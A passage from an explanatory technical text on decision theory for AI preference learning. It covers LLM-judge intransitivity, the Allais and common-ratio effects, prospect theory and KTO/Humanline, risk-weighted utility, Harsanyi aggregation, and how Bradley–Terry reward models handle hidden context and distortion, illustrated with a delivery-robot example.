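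Because this procedure removes much of the randomness, the cycles are harder to dismiss as noise than the same number of cycles in single human labels. But Jahan and colleagues did not compare the rates with a null model, and the order of the answers may have contributed to the cycles. A judge that always picked the first answer would produce a cycle if the pairs appeared as A–B, B–C and C–A, but not if the last pair appeared as A–C. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the answers in a separate test, agreement with human labels fell by about two percentage points for Gemini and Llama and rose by half a point for GPT-4o. By this rough measure, the two judges with more cycles, Gemini and Llama, were also more sensitive to order.

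Chawla and colleagues provide much stronger evidence because they used repeated pairs and a null model. They asked seven openly available language models to compare jokes, potential victims of a runaway car, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs, and each model saw every pair in both orders and with four versions of the instructions. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

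Every language model violated strong stochastic transitivity more than the single-scale model predicted on every task, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. The typical excess ranged from a negligible 0.0002 to 0.09, which is large for an average over all triples. These results are inconsistent with a single scale with independent noise. They don't show that the language models have cyclic preferences, since a mixture of transitive orders could also violate strong stochastic transitivity.

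Chawla and colleagues favour that explanation. They fitted a model in which each choice comes from one of up to five Bradley–Terry scales, with some choices made at random. This model often predicted held-out pairs better than a single scale did. On the city task, Denver ranked third on two of the scales fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices and 41st on the main one. The differences between scales on this task probably reflect confused knowledge rather than competing values.

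But the mixture can't be the whole explanation. On the isotope task, the fit gave only one scale for Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and OLMo 3 7B, yet all three models had clear excess violations. Errors specific to particular pairs could cause these violations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish correlated errors from several underlying orders.

An AI judge's preferences can also depend on whether it compares answers directly or scores them separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers that a judge had rejected to make them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Across four judges, the preference switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when the judge compared two answers, and in 9% when it scored each one separately. In another test, where the answers followed the instructions equally well,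 the judges gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons, although ties were allowed. Direct comparison therefore seems to turn irrelevant differences in style into apparent preferences.

Scoring answers separately can give more stable results than comparing them in pairs without being more accurate, because a judge that gives almost every answer a 6 will rarely change its scores. Scores also can't form a cycle, since numbers are always in order, so a developer who uses them has to check consistency another way, such as by scoring the same answers again with differently worded instructions.

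## Checking choices under risk

A labeller could pass every check so far and still have no vNM utility function, because only choices between lotteries can test the independence axiom. For seventy years, economists have measured how often people violate the axiom, mostly with money and mostly with two problems that Maurice Allais published in 1953.

### The Allais and common-ratio problems

In Allais's best-known problem, a person chooses between A and B, and then between C and D:

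- A: $1 million for certain.
- B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. Suppose some vNM utility u fits both choices, and write amounts in millions. Choosing A over B means that u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), so

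0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Choosing D over C means that 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other, whatever numbers u assigns. The only difference between the pairs is that A and B share an 89% chance of $1 million, while C and D share an 89% chance of nothing. Independence requires that a shared part not affect which option is preferred.

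In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave 72 people a version of Allais's problem with smaller, hypothetical sums in Israeli pounds. When offered 2,400 for certain or a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, 82% chose the certain 2,400. But 83% chose a 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400, and 61% made both of these choices.

Their other well-known test follows Allais's second problem, in which both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. Of 95 people, 80% chose 3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000. When the chances were a quarter as large, 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. With u(0) set to 0, the first majority choice requires u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). The second requires 0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000). Multiplying by four gives 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000), so again no u fits both choices.

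This contradiction arises only for a person who makes both choices, but the percentages describe a group. If the same 95 people answered both questions, at least 45% of them must have made both choices, because 80 and 65 add up to 145. Kahneman and Tversky reported that over half of their respondents violated expected utility theory. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) mentions that the raw data are lost, so nobody can now count how many respondents gave each pair of answers.

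### Could noise explain the pattern?

Constant noise on expected utility moves choice rates towards 50% as the chances of winning shrink, just as it did when a coin toss might make the robot crash anyway. If the noise is logistic, someone who takes the certain 3,000 in 80% of choices has log-odds of 1.39 of taking it. Dividing both options' chances of winning by four reduces the log-odds to 0.35, so she would take the 25% chance of 3,000 in 59% of choices. An analyst who saw the rate fall from 80% to 59% might conclude that she violates independence, although her underlying preferences satisfy it.

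But constant noise can't move one person's choice rate from one side of 50% to the other. She chooses an option more than half the time only if its expected utility is higher, and dividing the difference in expected utility by four doesn't change its sign. If she usually takes the certain 3,000 and also usually takes the 20% chance of 4,000, constant noise can't be the reason.

A group's rate of choosing the certain 3,000 can cross 50% even if no member's rate does. Suppose 70% of a group moderately prefer the certain 3,000, with log-odds of 3 for choosing it, and the others strongly prefer the gamble, with log-odds of −20. About 67% of all choices then favour the certain 3,000. When the chances of winning shrink, the majority picks the 3,000 option only 68% of the time, while the minority still almost always picks the gamble, so the group's rate drops to 48%.

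However, dividing a person's difference in expected utility by four can at most halve the rate at which she picks the 3,000 option, because her rate stays above 50% if she leans towards it and rises if she leans against it. So when 35% of a group take the 25% chance of 3,000, at most 70% could have taken the certain 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky found that 80% did. With 95 respondents, the extra ten points could be sampling error. But if the noise is logistic, at most about 50% could have taken the certain 3,000, and sampling error is a poor explanation for a gap of thirty points.

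Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object to using constant noise as the benchmark. If each lottery's appeal to a person includes a separate random error, the person's preferences at any given moment almost never satisfy independence. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's random expected utility they always do, so the choice rates should be exactly the same in both problems, and even a fall from 80% to 59% would count against the theory. Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend testing whether the majority choice changes, because that test is sound under both accounts. They are right about one person's repeated choices, but the example above shows that in a group, constant noise and differences between people can together produce a false alarm.

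#### Prices instead of choices

*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) tried to avoid the problem by asking participants for amounts. For example, a participant states the certain sum she values as much as an 80% chance of $100. She then states the prize for which she would value a 25% chance as much as a 20% chance of $100. Expected utility theory implies the same answer both times, and a higher second answer means that she tolerates more risk when all the chances are small. The 900 online participants showed no systematic tendency to give higher second answers. They also made paired choices, which showed how noise can create a common-ratio effect in someone without the underlying preference.

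Noise can also distort stated amounts. Suppose a participant's utility is the square root of the sum in dollars, so an 80% chance of $100 is worth 8 and her correct answer is $64. If her judgement is off by 0.4 in either direction, she says $58 or $71, which average about $64.20. Now suppose she names the prize that, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $100. The correct answer is still $64, but the same error shifts the prize's utility four times as far, so she says $41 or $92, which average about $66.60. Because the two averages differ, she appears to violate expected utility theory even though she satisfies it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove more generally that, with enough risk aversion and suitable errors, an expected-utility maximiser could produce any pair of average answers. Counting how often one answer exceeds the other avoids this distortion, but the result depends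 on how the two errors are related.

Their proof weakens the case against the common-ratio effect less than it might seem to. In the square-root example, noise pushes the averages towards the effect, so noise of this kind can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found no effect. Errors could hide a real preference only if they took some other form, and nobody has shown that participants' errors take such a form.

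#### How often the effect appears

Blavatskyy and colleagues collected 143 versions of the common-ratio problem from 39 articles, with 14,909 observations. They found the usual effect in 59.4% of the versions, no effect in 30.1% and the reverse effect in 10.5%. They counted a version as showing an effect if one kind of violation significantly outnumbered the other, though noise could cause such an imbalance. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied their stricter majority test to the same collection and found the usual effect in 41% of versions and the reverse in 7%. In the 2024 data from McGranaghan and colleagues, they found each in 10%.

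The choice of prizes and probabilities explains part of this difference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who follows prospect theory and offered her 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383, or 10.5%, produced the common-ratio reversal. In all of those, the certain sum was within 20% of the gamble's average payout. When the gamble is far better or far worse than the certain sum, a person makes the same choice however much both probabilities are scaled down, so most questions can't reveal a violation even in someone prone to it.

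The way a problem is presented also affects how often people show the common-ratio pattern. In one pair of experiments in the collection, 137 people answered a problem stated in ordinary probabilities, and 54 of them showed the pattern. When the same prizes and chances were given as frequencies, 11 people did. Blavatskyy and colleagues also found the pattern more often with large hypothetical prizes.

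In the latest large experiment, reported in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,102 people and varied the probabilities over 20 combinations. They found both of Allais's effects close to the classic problems, but over much of the remaining range they found a modest common-ratio effect, along with the reverse of the Allais pattern and a liking for mixtures. For example, mixing $27 for certain with a 90% chance of $35, nine parts to one, gives a 90% chance of $27, a 9% chance of $35 and a 1% chance of nothing. A person who likes mixtures prefers this to either of the original options. No vNM utility allows that preference, because the average utility of a mixture always lies between the averages for the options in it. The leading rival theories, including prospect theory with its usual assumptions, don't allow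 it either.

An owner with this taste would rather the robot took the shortcut on one run in ten, at random, than always or never. But the most common individual pattern accounted for only 15% of observations, and McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in people's answers was noise, so a developer can't assume that any given labeller violates independence in a particular way.

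### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky designed prospect theory to describe choices like these. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) revised it into what economists now call cumulative prospect theory, which works in four steps:

1. Compare each outcome with a reference point, often the status quo or what the person expected. Outcomes above it are gains and outcomes below it are losses.
2. Give a gain of x the value x^0.88, and a loss of x the value −2.25·x^0.88. Each further dollar matters slightly less than the last, and a loss matters more than twice as much as an equal gain. The second feature is loss aversion.
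3. Transform probabilities with the weighting function w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less.
4. Multiply each outcome's value by its decision weight, and add up. The weight of a gain is w(chance of doing at least that well) − w(chance of doing better). Losses work the same way, starting from the worst.

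The numbers are median estimates from 25 graduate students' judgments of gambles for money. They reproduce both majority choices in the common-ratio problem. If 4,000 has a value of 1, then 3,000 has a value of 0.78. An 80% chance is weighted as 61%, so a certain 3,000 has a higher value (0.78) than an 80% chance of 4,000 (0.61). Chances of 25% and 20% are weighted as 29% and 26%, which are much closer together than 100% and 61%, so a 20% chance of 4,000 has a higher value (0.26) than a 25% chance of 3,000 (0.23).

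With the same parameters, however, the theory predicts the wrong choice in Allais's own problem. It assigns B about one and a half times the value of A. The students had judged gambles for at most a few hundred dollars, and the curve estimated from their judgments is too straight for millions. The parameters evidently don't carry over from one range of outcomes to another.

The original findings have held up well in direct replications. Ruggeri and co-authors gave Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and reported in 2020 that 94% of the items replicated, though often with smaller effects. This shows that the majority choices are real, but it doesn't distinguish prospect theory from its rivals, because several theories predict the same choices for those questions.

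#### What a 5% chance of a crash counts as

Prospect theory changes what a developer should conclude from a standard gamble. The cautious owner's indifference at a 5% chance of Crash put her utility for Slow at 0.95. Suppose she expects a fast delivery, so that Fast is her reference point and both Slow and Crash are losses. By Tversky and Kahneman's function, she treats a 5% chance of a loss as

w(0.05) = 0.05^0.69 / (0.05^0.69 + 0.95^0.69)^(1/0.69) ≈ 0.11.

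Slow is therefore 11% as bad as Crash, not 5%. With Fast at 1 and Crash at 0, Slow is worth about 0.89.

This correction reverses the decision about the loading bay. A program that uses 0.89 for Slow sends the robot through, because the shortcut's average is 0.90. The owner would still refuse, because she treats a 10% chance of a crash as 17%, which makes the shortcut worth 0.83 to her. For every crash rate between 5% and 11%, the program that corrects her probabilities sends the robot through when she would refuse.

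The corrected figure also depends on her reference point, which nobody can observe directly. If Crash is her baseline, Fast and Slow are both gains, she treats a 95% chance of Fast as 79%, and Slow is worth 0.79. If Slow is her baseline, Fast is a gain and Crash is a loss, and Slow is worth 0.88. In that case, a developer who also regards loss aversion as a bias would divide her loss by 2.25 and get 0.76.

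One indifference point can't distinguish a utility of 0.95 without probability weighting from a utility of 0.89 with it, so the developer needs a second kind of question. She can ask the owner to choose between Slow and the shortcut, first as usual and then on a day when the robot has a 75% chance of crashing whichever route it takes. Independence requires the same answer both times. An owner with Tversky and Kahneman's weights (and Fast as her reference point) would reject the shortcut in the ordinary case but accept it on the bad day, when she would tolerate a crash rate of up to about 20% on the remaining runs.

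The developer should repeat each question about twenty times, as in the test for cycles. If she picks Slow at least 15 times in the ordinary case and the shortcut at least 15 times on the bad day, the reversal is hard to explain as noise, since coin flips would produce each result only 2% of the time.

### Learners that use prospect theory

A reward model that assumes expected utility cannot represent how a labeller weights probabilities. If she refuses a gamble because a 5% risk feels like 11%, the model can fit her refusal only by changing the scores of the outcomes. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, July 2026), a preliminary study, tested whether a learner does better if it allows for this weighting.

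The researchers simulated a robot moving among pedestrians. In each scene, the robot could choose from seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They ran each action 50 times to see how the pedestrians would react, and described every run by five features: clearance, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress, smoothness and collisions. Synthetic users then compared pairs of actions. Some users maximised the average reward, and others followed cumulative prospect theory, with either Tversky and Kahneman's parameters or stronger ones. One learner assumed expected utility, while the other estimated the reward and the prospect-theory parameters together. Both used the Bradley–Terry formula to model noise.

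The researchers measured each learner's regret in new scenes, meaning how much worse its chosen action was than the user's. When the user maximised the average, the expected-utility learner had lower regret because the prospect-theory learner had to estimate extra parameters for no benefit. When the user followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner improved steadily with more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner levelled off at a higher regret. These results held over five random seeds.

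The experiment used synthetic users, so it shows that a learner does better when its assumptions match the process that generated the data, but not that real users of robots follow prospect theory. Real users would also have to understand the risks of each action, whereas the synthetic users were given exact probabilities based on all 50 runs. Fifty runs are too few to detect rare disasters reliably, since an action with a 1% chance of a collision would cause no collisions in about 60% of sets of 50 runs. Regret is measured against the user's own choice, so a developer who considers probability weighting an error would want a different measure.

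#### KTO and Humanline

Two methods for training language models borrow more loosely from prospect theory. Ethayarajh and co-authors introduced one of these, KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), in 2024. It needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer, rather than a comparison between two answers. In place of money, KTO uses log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much more likely the answer has become since the start of training. It compares this with a reference point, the average of the same quantity over the model's own answers. It then applies an S-shaped value function, so a change matters less the further the answer already is from the reference point. Separate weights for desirable and undesirable answers allow for loss aversion.

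KTO keeps the reference point and general shape of prospect theory's value function, but replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power function with a logistic curve. Developers usually set its two weights to balance the numbers of good and bad examples, rather than to match measured loss aversion. KTO also leaves out probability weighting.

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add the weighting. They argue that people overestimate how often a language model produces extremely good or bad outputs, and that training should sample outputs in the proportions people perceive. They prove that the clipping in common training methods, which limits how much a single token can change the model, is a special case of sampling with such a distortion. Their method updates the reference model every few steps and lets each token's probability ratio rise and fall by different amounts before clipping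 it. On instruction-following, models trained on freshly generated answers had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as models trained on a fixed data set. Applying the Humanline method to the fixed data closed this gap.

Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of a model's outputs in the same way as the probabilities of winning money. They acknowledge this assumption, but nobody measured whether it holds. They also motivate the theory with a gamble that gives an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100, and wrongly claim that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require a person to value it at its average of $60. Someone whose utility rises more slowly as she gets richer can satisfy all the axioms and value the gamble at much less than $60.

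KTO and Humanline don't address the owner's problem, because the labellers still judge finished answers. Both use prospect theory to describe how training treats a model's probabilities. A developer who uses either method still doesn't know whether a labeller would accept a 5% chance of a disastrous answer.

#### When the labeller is a language model

Correcting a language model's choices for human probability weighting could easily make them worse. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a standard series of lotteries and fitted prospect theory to their choices. For two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the fit was too poor to use. Among the others, estimates of loss aversion ranged from 0.01, or almost ignoring losses, to 4. GPT-5-Mini had a weighting exponent of 2.89, compared with 0.685 for people. At 2.89, a 5% chance counts as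 about 0.02%, so the model would practically ignore a risk that a person exaggerates. All seven models are small or older, and estimates for newer ones may differ. The developer can check the judge she uses by giving it the same questions about the shortcut that the owner gets.

### Errors to correct or attitudes to respect

Suppose the owner does reverse her choice on the bad day. The developer can build a program that copies her choices under risk, or one that estimates her utilities and maximises their plain average. Which is better depends on whether violating independence is a mistake.

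Leonard Savage, who extended expected utility theory to cases without given probabilities, thought that it was. He chose A and D himself when he first met Allais's problem. Then he imagined a draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
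| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

For tickets 12 to 100, A gives the same as B, and C gives the same as D, so only the first eleven tickets matter to either choice. For those tickets, A gives the same as C, and B gives the same as D. Savage decided he preferred C to D after all, and said he had corrected an error.

A different argument is meant to show that violations lead to a sure loss of money. Suppose a person makes both majority choices in the common-ratio problem. She holds a ticket that will give her 3,000 if she passes a draw with a 25% chance of success. Before the draw, a dealer offers to replace the 3,000 with an 80% chance of 4,000. That would give her a 20% chance of 4,000 overall, which she prefers, so she pays 1 to switch. If she passes the draw, she faces an 80% chance of 4,000 and would rather have 3,000 for certain, so she pays another 1 to switch back. Either way,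 she ends up with 1 or 2 less than her original ticket would have given her.

The argument works only if she is short-sighted. If she foresees that she will switch back, she won't pay for the first exchange. Edward McClennen and Mark Machina offered another reply, that she can keep to her original plan because the risk she has already run is a reason to judge the remaining gamble differently. Either way she avoids the sure loss. These replies are more convincing for a robot whose policy is fixed before it starts than for one that replans at every step, because the second kind may abandon a plan that was best under its own objective a moment earlier.

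Allais denied that his choices were errors. He held that a reasonable person may care about the whole spread of possible results, including how certain a good result is, and that the independence axiom rules this out without justification. A 1% risk of getting nothing spoils a guaranteed fortune, but someone who will probably get nothing anyway would hardly notice it.

Lara Buchak developed this view in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her theory, a person has utilities, probabilities and also a risk function r, which expresses how much she cares about improving her chances of better results compared with the worst case. For the robot,

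value = u(Crash) + r(chance of Slow or better) · (u(Slow) − u(Crash)) + r(chance of Fast) · (u(Fast) − u(Slow)).

If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. With r(p) = p², the person is cautious and can make Allais's choices consistently. If the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, then A is worth 1, B 0.990, C 0.012 and D 0.020, so she chooses A over B and D over C. The formula resembles prospect theory, but it has no reference point, and r represents how much the person has decided to care about probabilities she knows, not a misperception of them.

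If the cautious owner has this risk function, her standard gamble gives Slow a utility of 0.95² = 0.9025. A shortcut with a crash rate of 9.5% has an average utility of 0.905, so a program that maximises average utility would choose it over Slow. Under her risk function, however, the shortcut is worth only 0.905², or about 0.82, so the program's choice fails to reflect part of what she wants.

Evidence is mixed on whether people stand by their choices after reflection. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people the arguments for and against the independence axiom, and most of those who had made Allais's choices kept them. In a 2022 experiment, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first asked participants which axioms they wanted to follow, then showed them where their choices violated those axioms. Many revised their choices to fit the axioms. People may feel pressure to obey a rule they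 have just endorsed, so this result isn't decisive, but it suggests that some violations are mistakes by the person's own standards.

A developer can put the same question to the owner by showing her the two answers about the shortcut side by side, expressing the 5% as 50 crashes in 1,000 runs, and asking whether she wants to change either answer. If she does, the revised answers may satisfy independence. If she keeps both, replacing her 0.95 with 0.89 based on 25 students' judgements about money would be hard to defend, because it would mean accepting risks she has knowingly refused.

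The question should also specify how many runs she is choosing for. With r(p) = p², she accepts a crash rate of at most 5% on a single run. But if she judges a thousand independent runs together and cares about their total utility, the number of crashes becomes fairly predictable, and she would accept a rate of about 9.2% on each. That is close to the 9.75% she would accept if she maximized expected utility. An owner who answers as if for a single delivery may therefore want choices much closer to expected utility for a year's deliveries, provided that no single crash could end the business.

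## Combining comparisons from many people

Most reward models learn from many people's comparisons, and the program that fits the score usually has no information about who made which choice. Even if every labeller satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the developer still has to decide how to combine their utilities into one number. Fitting a single score to pooled labels also combines the utilities, but in a way few developers would choose deliberately.

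### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Suppose a delivery company must choose one setting for all the robots that serve a street, which can either leave parcels outside (Doorstep) or carry them in (Indoors). Each customer's utility is measured on a scale from 0 for no delivery to 1 for the best delivery they can imagine. Sixty per cent of customers would slightly rather not have a robot in the house, so their utility is 0.6 for Doorstep and 0.5 for Indoors. The other 40% can't lift a parcel, so their utility is 0 for Doorstep and 1 for Indoors. Average utility is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36 for Doorstep and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70 for Indoors.

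John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities in this way in 1955. His theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so person i has a vNM utility u_i.
- The preferences that guide decisions for the group satisfy the same axioms, and have a vNM utility W.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group's preferences are indifferent too.

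It follows that W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_n u_n + c.

To prove it, we describe each lottery by the list of utilities it gives to the n people. By the third premise, two lotteries with the same list have the same W, so W depends only on the list. If we mix two lotteries in some proportion, each person's utility for the mixture is the average of her utilities for the two, weighted in that proportion. By the second premise, the mixture's W is the same weighted average of the two lotteries' W values. A function of the list that preserves these averages must be a weighted sum of the utilities plus a constant.

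The theorem does not determine the weights. Each person's utility has an arbitrary unit, so doubling her utilities and halving her weight changes nothing. The figures of 0.36 and 0.70 come from measuring every customer's utility on a scale from no delivery to the best imaginable one, and weighting all customers equally. Equal weighting is a judgement about fairness, and no set of choices between lotteries could confirm it, because a person would make the same choices whatever her weight. If the company gave a customer who can't lift parcels less than 0.15 times the weight of any other customer, Doorstep would win.

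Some economists reject the argument itself. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that when two people want something only one of them can have, tossing a coin is fairer than giving it to one of them outright. A weighted sum of utilities can't be higher for the coin toss than for both certain outcomes, so anyone who agrees with Diamond must reject independence for the group. Amartya Sen objected that vNM utilities need not measure how well off people are. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, an assumption that fails when labellers have different beliefs about a robot's crash rate.

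### Noise as a hidden weight

Now suppose the company learns from comparisons instead of measuring utilities. Each customer follows the Bradley–Terry model, and her log-odds of choosing one option over another are k times the difference in her utilities. A larger k means less noise. If every customer is equally likely to supply a label, the pooled rate of choosing Doorstep is

0.6 · σ(0.1k) + 0.4 · σ(−k).

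At k = 10, Doorstep wins 44% of comparisons, and the fitted score correctly ranks Indoors higher. At k = 30, Doorstep wins 57% and is ranked higher, although nobody's utilities have changed. The ranking reverses at a k of about 16.

The customers who can't lift parcels already choose Indoors almost every time at k = 10, so less noise can't add to their influence. The others choose Doorstep 73% of the time at k = 10 and 95% at k = 30. As noise disappears, the comparison becomes a simple vote, which Doorstep wins with 60%. When everyone's choices are very noisy, σ(kd) is close to ½ + kd/4 for a utility difference d, so the pooled rate depends almost entirely on the average difference and favours Indoors.

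People also differ in how noisy their choices are. If only the customers who prefer Doorstep became more careful, so that their k rose from 10 to 30, Doorstep would again win 57% of comparisons. When utility differences are small, each person's effect on the pooled rate is proportional to her k, so k acts like one of Harsanyi's weights. A labeller who reads slowly, knows the subject or is fluent in the language of the answers gets more influence than an equally affected person who is tired or unsure. People who supply more labels also get more influence.

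Response times, which ResponseRank uses as a clue to strength of preference, could also help recover average utility. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in utility, with random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two boundaries. The method assumes all labellers have the same boundary, which amounts to the same k for everyone. A labeller who habitually answers after little thought may therefore seem to have stronger preferences than she does.

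### Hidden context and the Borda count

A labeller's identity is one example of hidden context, the term Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use in *Distributional Preference Learning* for anything that affects labels but is missing from the program's input. Other examples are the day of the week, the criterion a labeller was told to use, and her momentary errors. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poor students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but badly hurts the few who need the money.

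Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when hidden context affects the labels, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, the average chance of beating the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate score for each option. (*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also credits the result to Anderson and co-authors in 2009.)

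At the best fit, the model's predicted number of wins for each option equals the actual number, because otherwise raising or lowering that option's score would improve the fit. Under the model, an option with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must put the options in the same order as their actual win rates.

The Borda count depends on which options people compare. Suppose the company also asks about Hallway, where the robot leaves the parcel just inside the door. Everyone thinks this is worse than Indoors, but customers who can't lift parcels still prefer it to Doorstep. To exclude noise, suppose that customers always choose the option they prefer. The table gives their utilities and those of customers on a second street, who have the same rankings but different strengths of preference.

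| | Doorstep | Indoors | Hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| First street, 60% of customers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| First street, 40% of customers | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| First street, average utility | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Second street, 60% of customers | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second street, 40% of customers | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second street, average utility | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Borda count on both streets | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

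When only Doorstep and Indoors are compared, Doorstep scores higher because it wins 60% of the time. Adding Hallway puts Indoors on top, because Indoors beats Hallway every time and Doorstep beats Hallway only 60% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit then predicts that people will choose Doorstep over Indoors in 42% of comparisons, although they do so in 60%. A developer could put Doorstep back on top by adding a slightly worse version of it. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, work from 2025 shows that suitably reweighting the comparisons can protect the ranking from such near-duplicates.

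The two streets produce identical comparisons, but average utility favours Indoors on the first and Doorstep on the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic algorithm can recover the order of average utilities for every population, even with unlimited comparisons. On the second street, most people prefer the option with the higher average utility in every pair, yet the Borda count puts Indoors first. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that such cases exist, so checking that the majority agrees with average utility wouldn't be enough to show that the Borda count does.

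They also find a condition under which the fitted score does rank options by average utility. Each person's utility for an option differs from the average utility for that option by some amount. If these differences have the same distribution for every option and are independent between options, the score ranks the options correctly, apart from some unusual distributions. This condition might hold if the only hidden context were random error. It fails on the first street, where anyone who values Doorstep more than average values Indoors less than average. Even where the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only the order of the options, not the distances between their scores.

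The Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an option with that option's percentile among all the options, then averages the percentiles across people. If a person's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, percentiles compress the extremes, so an option that would be disastrous for her counts as only slightly worse than one she merely dislikes. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, this can be harmful, as it is for the poorer students, but it can also prevent a few people with extreme preferences from dominating.

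Labellers may also gain by lying. If the 60% on the first street claimed to prefer Hallway to Indoors, the Borda counts would become 0.6 for Doorstep, 0.4 for Indoors and 0.5 for Hallway, and their favourite, Doorstep, would win.

#### Learning a distribution of scores

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each option a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the loss when a labeller chooses A over B is

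−log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Another version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context strongly affects how people judge the option.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers, in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The program's input didn't include which criterion each label followed. To detect hidden context, they measured the share of variation in scores that the answers themselves explained. For the bell-curve version, this was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the method detected the conflict between the two criteria.

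They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
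| Bell curve, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, low score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several fixed scores, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several fixed scores, low score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "low score" is the 1st percentile of an answer's distribution of scores, so an answer does well only if it looks good under almost any hidden context. All of the improvement came from using this cautious score, since choosing answers by their mean scores led to harmful answers more often than using the ordinary model did. The experiment tested reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them.

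The bell-curve loss also treats a person's values for the two options as independent, but on the first street they aren't. No distribution learned from comparisons can distinguish the two streets, because their labels are the same. A wide distribution gives the developer a reason to investigate who disagrees and why, but she can't get the average utility from it.

### Distortion

Since no method can always find the option with the highest average utility, it makes sense to ask how far short a method can fall. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, which social choice theorists already used to judge voting rules. It is the worst-case value, over all populations, of

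(highest average utility any allowed policy achieves) / (average utility of the policy the method chooses).

A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of what is possible. Choosing Doorstep on the first street would give a ratio of 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9.

Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same k, and that data are unlimited. Their bounds depend on the number

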